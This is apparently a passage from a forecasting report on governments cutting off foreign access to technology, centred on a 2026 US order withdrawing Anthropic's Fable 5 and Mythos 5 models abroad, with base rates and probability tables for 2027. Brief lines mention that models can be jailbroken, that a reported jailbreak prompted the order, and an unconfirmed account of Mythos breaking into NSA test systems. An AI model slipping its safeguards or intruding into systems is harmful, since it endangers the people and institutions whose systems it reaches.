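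Of the 12 technology cutoffs that have ended, five ended when companies met the government's demands and five when governments struck a deal. In the other two, Nepal and Canada backed down without getting what they wanted, Nepal in the face of deadly protests and Canada after 36 years. Deals were more common than in TIES, where negotiated settlements make up about 19% of known outcomes.

### Who can cut others off

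The United States ordered seven of the 11 supplier-side cutoffs and China two. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why so few governments have this power. People join the networks that others already use, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. A government can watch what passes through a hub (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect") if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the order.

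Canada in 1974 and Japan in 2019 had a simpler kind of power, because each had a buyer that depended heavily on it. That power faded as the buyers found alternatives.

The United States has used sanctions and export controls, which it originally built for banks and goods, to cut off online services. Under American orders, a prosecutor lost his email, an Italian web host lost its internet address and hundreds of millions of people lost access to an AI model. These cases contradict an earlier conclusion by Farrell and Newman, who tested their theory on bank messaging and the internet. They concluded that the United States could exploit the internet for spying but could not use it as a chokepoint, because it had no institution able to make online companies cut others off.

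They also attributed American restraint to several administrations' belief that an open internet served the country's interests, an explanation that has held up better than their first. As with GPS, the government had more power than it used, and a later administration could decide to use it.

A chokepoint is less useful against a country that has one of its own. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which looks back at Cold War export controls, questions whether controls on China will work as well as their advocates claim. The 2025 deal that traded design software for rare earths supports that doubt.

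### Rivals, allies and bystanders

Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that governments often sanction adversaries but win few concessions from them, while the rarer sanctions against allies win more. An adversary holds out even when sanctions hurt it badly, because it fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next dispute. An ally expects fewer disputes, so it has less to fear from conceding.

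The durations fit his argument mainly because of app bans. Two of the eight cutoffs between rivals ended within 100 days, compared with seven of the other ten. India's ban on Chinese apps and Russia's block on American platforms have no known end, while the five app bans between countries on better terms ended within six weeks. Among supplier-side cutoffs the difference almost disappears, with two of the six between rivals and two of the other five ending within 100 days.

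The concessions fit Drezner's theory less well. Ukraine regained its images after five days and a round of talks, much as the theory would predict. But South Korea held out against Japan for more than three years, partly because its chipmakers found other suppliers, and India never accepted the inspections Canada wanted. China, a rival, won American concessions within about three months of restricting rare earths.

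TIES also suggests that sanctions against allies are not rare. The United States was the most frequent target, followed by Japan and South Korea, both American allies. The European Union came fifth, just behind China. But almost half of the TIES cases are pure trade disputes, which are common between friendly countries. Allies may therefore face frequent threats over steel or farm goods and still rarely lose access to a sensitive technology.

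Drezner's theory explains little about the two broadest cutoffs. When China restricted rare earths and the United States restricted Anthropic's models, most of the countries affected had no part in the dispute. The United States was not asking Britain for anything, for example, so no British concession could have restored access.

Foreign users may have got Fable 5 back quickly because Americans had lost it too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. A company with such checks could obey a similar order without disconnecting its American customers, and foreign users would then not have millions of Americans also pressing for access.

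## What should forecasters expect for AI?

There is about a 10% chance that in 2027 the United States will again order a company to withdraw a released AI model from all foreigners. Such an order would probably last a few weeks, but most of the expected loss comes from the small chance of a very long one. The 10% estimate is based on one past event and several judgements, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

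### Five events to forecast separately

The question "Will governments cut off foreign access to AI?" is too vague to forecast. In 2026, one person could have answered yes because Anthropic's models went offline, another because Indonesia blocked Grok, and a third because OpenAI held back GPT-5.6. These events have different causes and very different base rates.

Each estimate below covers 1 January to 31 December 2027.

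| Event | Test | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Another American order withdraws a deployed model from all foreigners | A binding order ends access within 30 days of notice, the public abroad could use the model before it, and allied countries get no exemption | 10% |
| A supplier government cuts off one allied country | A binding order ends that country's access to a leading model for more than seven days | 1% |
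| The United States cuts off a rival country | A binding order ends existing supply of AI chips, chip-design software or models to China or Russia within 30 days of notice | 35% |
| A country bans a leading AI service | A government blocks ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek for existing users nationwide for at least a day | 60% |
| A foreign release starts late | At the US government's request, an American developer keeps a new model from foreigners for at least a week | 90% |

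A late release is not a revocation, but it is on the list because people often confuse the two.

A forecasting question can miss a cutoff because of how it is worded. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered controls on frontier AI that took effect by 31 July 2026. The order against Anthropic fell within that window, but the question excluded controls limited to a single company, so even a perfect forecast would have given no warning of the June cutoff.

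### What one event can show

OpenAI opened its API to outside developers in June 2020. In the 6.5 years since, the United States has withdrawn a deployed model from all foreigners once. The rate formula therefore gives a chance of 1 − (6.5/7.5)^1.5, or about 19%, of another such withdrawal in the next year. Counting only the four years since ChatGPT's release gives 1 − (4/5)^1.5, or about 28%.

Both starting dates are defensible. The government could have restricted the API in 2020, but few foreigners depended on it and the models could do little that would worry a security official.

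The shortage of events matters more than the choice of date. On 11 June 2026, the day before the order, the same formula gave about 7%, so that one order nearly tripled the estimate. The 90% range for the underlying rate is 0.03 to 0.60 orders a year, which puts the chance of an order next year between 3% and 45%. AI's own history cannot narrow that range much, so the estimate has to draw on other technologies and on what has changed since June.

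### Does the older record apply to AI?

Hosting is the clearest reason to expect more cutoffs of AI than of older technologies. Users of a hosted model have no stockpile to fall back on, so a cutoff order is more effective and governments are more tempted to issue one. Such an order is also easy to issue, as in June, when one letter from the Commerce Department was enough.

New reasons for governments to act also arise more often with AI than with most technologies. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, points out that every modern language model can be jailbroken, so each release is another possible trigger for a cutoff. The models are also becoming more dangerous if misused. FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner relayed an account from the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) that Mythos had broken into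 almost all of the agency's classified test systems within hours. An editor who passed on the story warned against taking it literally.

However, cutting off foreign access to AI costs the supplier's country more. The United States earned nothing from foreigners' use of GPS, whereas AI companies sell subscriptions all over the world. Rozenshtein noted in June that the government wanted to end the ban quickly because a long one could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

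Foreign customers can also switch to other suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in the online journal Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. That makes a cutoff less useful, but governments may still impose one, as they did on encryption for Russian firms in 2022.

The quick reversal in June is harder to interpret. Officials may have learned that such orders are more trouble than they are worth, or that 18 days of disruption can win commitments from a company that had refused a request. Commerce has kept the right to reimpose the controls, so the threat still has some force.

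Since June, the government has also been reviewing more models before release, so the problems it finds there lead to a delay instead of a recall. FutureSearch adds that Anthropic's rivals have cooperated more readily with the government, which makes an order against them less likely.

The 10% estimate combines these considerations in three steps:

| Step | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own record | One order in 6.5 years | 19% |
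| Older technologies | Add their record, weighted as ten years of AI history | 7% |
| Hosting, legal tools and new capabilities | Double | 14% |
| Review before release, and the cost to American firms | Cut by a quarter | About 10% |

For the older technologies, only orders that covered every foreign country count as events. China's rare-earth licences are the only such order among the eight technologies since July 2019, when the recent run of cutoffs began. That is one event in about 59 technology-years, or 1.7% a year. Weighting this record as ten years of AI history adds ten years and 0.17 of an event to the original formula, with the 0.17 replacing the half event. The chance is then 1 − (16.5/17.5)^1.17, or about 7%. It is 9% if the older record gets five years' weight and 5% if it gets twenty.

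The doubling and the cut are judgements that no data set can confirm. A forecaster who thinks hosting triples the risk and reviews make no difference would arrive at 20%. Someone who thinks the two adjustments cancel out would stay at 7%.

### Allies, rivals, national bans and late releases

A cutoff aimed at one ally has little precedent. The closest case since 2000 is Japan's controls on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Ukraine lost access to American satellite images for only five days, which is too short to count. One case in 218 technology-years gives a chance of about 0.7% a year. We raise the estimate to 1% because AI companies can block a country far more easily than they can check users' nationality. OpenAI and Anthropic already block several countries.

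Rivals face a much higher risk. After the first American letters restricting AI chip exports in August 2022, the United States suddenly cut off Chinese buyers three more times in about 4.3 years, which implies a 52% chance of another cutoff within a year. But all three came before June 2025, and the two governments have been trading concessions since then, so 35% is more reasonable. An order covering only AI models is much less likely, because the leading American companies already refuse to serve China.

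Since ChatGPT's release, governments have blocked a leading chatbot nationwide three times, in Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia. The formula gives a 54% chance of another block next year, or 43% if the Grok bans in Indonesia and Malaysia count as one episode. More people use chatbots now and governments are blocking other platforms more often, which justifies raising the estimate to 60%. The risk in any one country is far smaller, at about 0.4% a year, based on three blocks in about 780 country-years.

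Late foreign releases have become almost routine. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic has released both successors to Mythos 5, versions 5.1 and 5.2, only to vetted American organisations. The release of GPT-5.6 shows how a delay can happen without a government order. *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* (Wright, 2026) cites reporting that OpenAI had discussed the launch with federal officials for weeks and had already planned to stagger it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Sam Altman and advised against even a staggered launch until other agencies had approved.

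### Expected days without a model

The expected loss of access is the chance of an order multiplied by the average length of an order. The three restrictions that Commerce imposed by letter alone lasted 96, 40 and 18 days, an average of 51. The two that it also wrote into public rules are still in force after more than three years.

Suppose that nine out of ten future orders against AI models last 51 days on average and the tenth lasts three years. The overall average is then about 156 days. With a 10% chance of an order, the expected loss of access is about 16 days, and the three-year order accounts for 70% of it. The expected loss would be five days without any three-year orders and 26 days if two orders in ten lasted that long.

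Most forecasters should care about days of access lost within a given year. An order that begins in mid-2027 can block access for at most half of that year, however long it lasts. On the same assumptions, the expected loss within 2027 is about six days.

The number of days actually lost will probably not be close to these averages, because there is a 90% chance of losing none, and any order would probably last weeks. The averages also assume that the customer uses the developer the order hits. For a customer who thinks half of the risk falls on its own supplier, they are half as large.

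Users who lose access to one model also seldom lose access to all AI. Anthropic's older models kept working in June. New versions also appear quickly, and Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5 within about five months. A three-year order against a single version would therefore do little harm after the first few months, unless it also covered that version's successors. A long order might well cover them, since the conditions in Lutnick's final letter to Anthropic covered future models.

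### Is there an American "kill switch"?

After the June order, many Europeans feared that Washington had a "kill switch", a power to shut off American technology abroad to pressure allies. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, argues that these fears were overblown. He says officials reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak and used export controls because they had no other tool. He writes that the White House could coerce allies without making some of America's most profitable companies switch off their own services.

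Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, also points out that the administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 because it feared losing the market to Huawei. Officials who worry about losing the Chinese market should worry even more about losing the European one.

European and Canadian leaders drew a different lesson. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that week that they feared arbitrary American rules could cut off their projects at any time. Euronews covered the European reaction the day after the order in *'Wake-up call'* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach "volatile", even though Washington had just lifted the controls. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI,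 described a wider change, in which governments decide who may use a model as a matter of national security and no longer in open politics.

Recent negotiations support the allies' concern. At the G7 summit in mid-June, the administration rejected exemptions for allies as "completely illogical", according to FutureSearch. Later that month Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital-policy official, went to Washington to sign an agreement on AI supply chains. Reiners reports that his top request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, and that he did not get one. The EU and Canada have since been looking to work together on alternatives to American AI.

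Reiners is probably right about the motive, since nothing in the public accounts suggests that the order was meant to extract anything from Britain or France. But foreign users lose the model whatever the motive, and his explanation gives them another reason to worry. If export controls are Commerce's only tool for recalling a dangerous model, safety problems inside the United States will keep leading to cutoffs abroad. A law that let the government recall a model directly would make such orders less necessary.

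He also writes that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit. That fits the restrictions on new models but not Fable 5, which foreigners could use again two weeks later.

Reiners and allied officials are partly forecasting different events. Reiners mainly argues that the United States is unlikely to single out an ally, and the 1% estimate supports this view. Allied officials have more reason to worry about an order that covers everyone, which is about ten times as likely. Reiners and the officials agree that Washington should guarantee access.

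### How earlier forecasts turned out

People had proposed export controls on AI models years before June, but few forecasters expected the form they took. Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy suggested such controls in April 2023, and traders in a small play-money market, Manifold's *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models*, have put the chance of such a policy by 2028 at 77%. Whether a temporary letter to one company counts as a policy is debatable. In the scenario *AI 2027*, allies were not told about new models. But *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (lifearchitect, 2026) notes that the scenario's export controls were mostly on chips, and that pulling a model from paying customers went further than anything in it.

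Once the models were offline, forecasters turned to when they would return and whether the government would do it again.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will Fable 5 return before 1 July? | 57%, Kalshi, mid-June | Just missed; it returned on 1 July |
| Will it return before 17 July? | 75%, Kalshi, mid-June | Yes |
| When will Americans get it back? | Median of 9 July, FutureSearch, 23 June | 1 July |
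| Will foreigners get it back in 2026? | Probably not, FutureSearch, June | Yes, on 1 July |
| Will the US remove another major model from the American public in 2026? | 44%, Polymarket, 4 July | Not so far |
| Will more American models face export orders in 2026? | 52%, Manifold, June | None known |
| Will OpenAI or xAI be legally forced to restrict a model before 2027? | 40%, Manifold | None known |
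| Will another developer get a comparable order by the end of 2026? | 12%, FutureSearch | None known |

The early forecasts of Fable's return were fairly good. FutureSearch and the prediction market Kalshi both expected it within about a month. A separate FutureSearch forecast on 20 June had a median of 2 July, one day after the actual return, and gave a 10% chance that Americans would still be waiting after 28 August.

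Prices then swung sharply on Polymarket, another prediction market. On 24 June traders gave a 65% chance that Fable would return by 1 July, up 37 points in a day, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026), a page that tracks the market. But Orrery's figures show that a similar contract, due to close on 3 July, was at only about 24% on 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the controls, before it jumped to 99%. Traders may have lost hope when Mythos came back on 26 June without Fable. Whatever the reason, the market gave users little warning that access would return.

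FutureSearch calls its forecast about foreigners its "clear miss". It had expected Anthropic to start checking nationality in July and to restore access for Americans before foreigners. It gave a 30% chance that the government's main worry was foreign access and a 52% chance that the dispute was mostly political. Even so, it expected the restriction on foreigners, which was the order's formal target, to be the last one officials lifted. Officials lifted it at the same time as the other restrictions.

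Forecasts of a repeat seem to have been too high. The 44% price came from a thinly traded market, with about $6,100 available to trade, according to Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* (2026). On the same day, the rate formula would have given about 11% for the rest of the year. If nothing happens by 31 December, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, a common measure of error, will be 0.19 for the market's 44% and 0.01 for FutureSearch's 12%. One quiet half-year would not prove 44% wrong, but it would be evidence for the lower figures.

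Related prediction markets had too little trading to provide much evidence. A Polymarket contract on whether the United States would remove public access to a major Chinese AI model in 2026 stood at 22% after less than $25 of trading, according to Orrery's *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model*.

The Polymarket question on removing another major model is also a poor guide to whether foreign users will lose access, because it counts only orders that take a model away from the public inside the United States. If Anthropic obeyed a new order by cutting off foreigners while continuing to serve Americans, the market could still resolve to "no" at the end of the year. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* covers orders based on nationality but excludes informal requests such as the one about GPT-5.6.

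FutureSearch puts the chance of a comparable order against another developer at 20% by mid-2027 and 30% by the end of 2027. If 2026 ends without one, those figures imply about a 20% chance during 2027. That is twice this report's estimate, partly because FutureSearch asks a broader question, which counts any order that restricts a deployed model.

FutureSearch also gives a 92% chance that a model of the Mythos class will be on general sale on 21 May 2027. It attributes five or six points of the remaining risk to a government restriction in force that day. That seems high, because the government would have to issue about one 18-day order a year, like the one in June, to produce a 5% chance on any given day. The forecast therefore implies either frequent orders or long ones. FutureSearch counts an American-only service as available, so its estimate leaves out orders that would cut off only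 foreigners.

### What to change in forecasts and plans

Forecasts of how quickly AI spreads abroad need little adjustment for sudden cutoffs. The expected loss of access is six days, under 2% of a year, and applies to only one developer's models. Late releases matter more because they are very likely. If foreigners regularly get the best models a month after Americans, they will start adopting each new model a month later, even if no government ever revokes access.

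The risk should widen the range of revenue forecasts more than it lowers the central forecast. A developer that earns $10 billion a year abroad and faces half of the total risk would have an expected loss in 2027 of about $80 million, or three days' foreign revenue. It would have a 95% chance of losing nothing, but a long order that began in the middle of the year could cost it $5 billion.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) similarly concluded that the ban hardly moved its central forecast for Anthropic's stock-market listing but made very bad outcomes more likely. Bove had also warned that the risk of another switch-off could remain a concern for the listing. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before FutureSearch's median date.

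A developer's promises cannot protect customers from an order like the one in June. Anthropic has committed not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, according to FutureSearch, but that commitment does not bind the Commerce Department. Forrester, a technology research firm, advises buyers in *Total Recall* to consider who can switch a model off and how little warning they would get. Futurum, a rival firm, makes the same point about relying on a single provider in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* (2026).

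A backup is worth buying if it costs less than the losses it prevents. A firm that would lose $20,000 for each day without its model, and whose supplier carries half the risk, has an expected loss of about $60,000 in 2027. A spare account with another developer probably costs much less than that, though the firm would also have to test that its software works with the other model.

Which backup works depends on whom the order covers. In June a second American supplier was enough, because the letter named only Anthropic. A second American supplier would not help if an order covered every American developer or targeted the customer's country. A downloaded model would help in both cases. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported in July that American restrictions were increasing business interest in such models. Many of the best downloadable models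 are Chinese. Reiners thinks Europeans may find them hard to resist because they cost much less to run, even as the EU grows warier of Chinese technology.

National AI projects are hard to justify by the number of days of access a country can expect to lose. In June, allied countries lost access to two models for less than three weeks, and only one of them had been available to the public, for three days before the cutoff. A government might still pay for its own model to insure against a long cutoff, or to strengthen its position when it asks Washington for guarantees.

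Forecasters should therefore expect more national projects than the risk of a cutoff alone would suggest. Dislike of dependence was enough to get Galileo built, and the June order gave supporters of national AI a much better example than Galileo's supporters had. But a country that builds its own model will probably train it on American chips, and Viola failed to get a guarantee for those as well.
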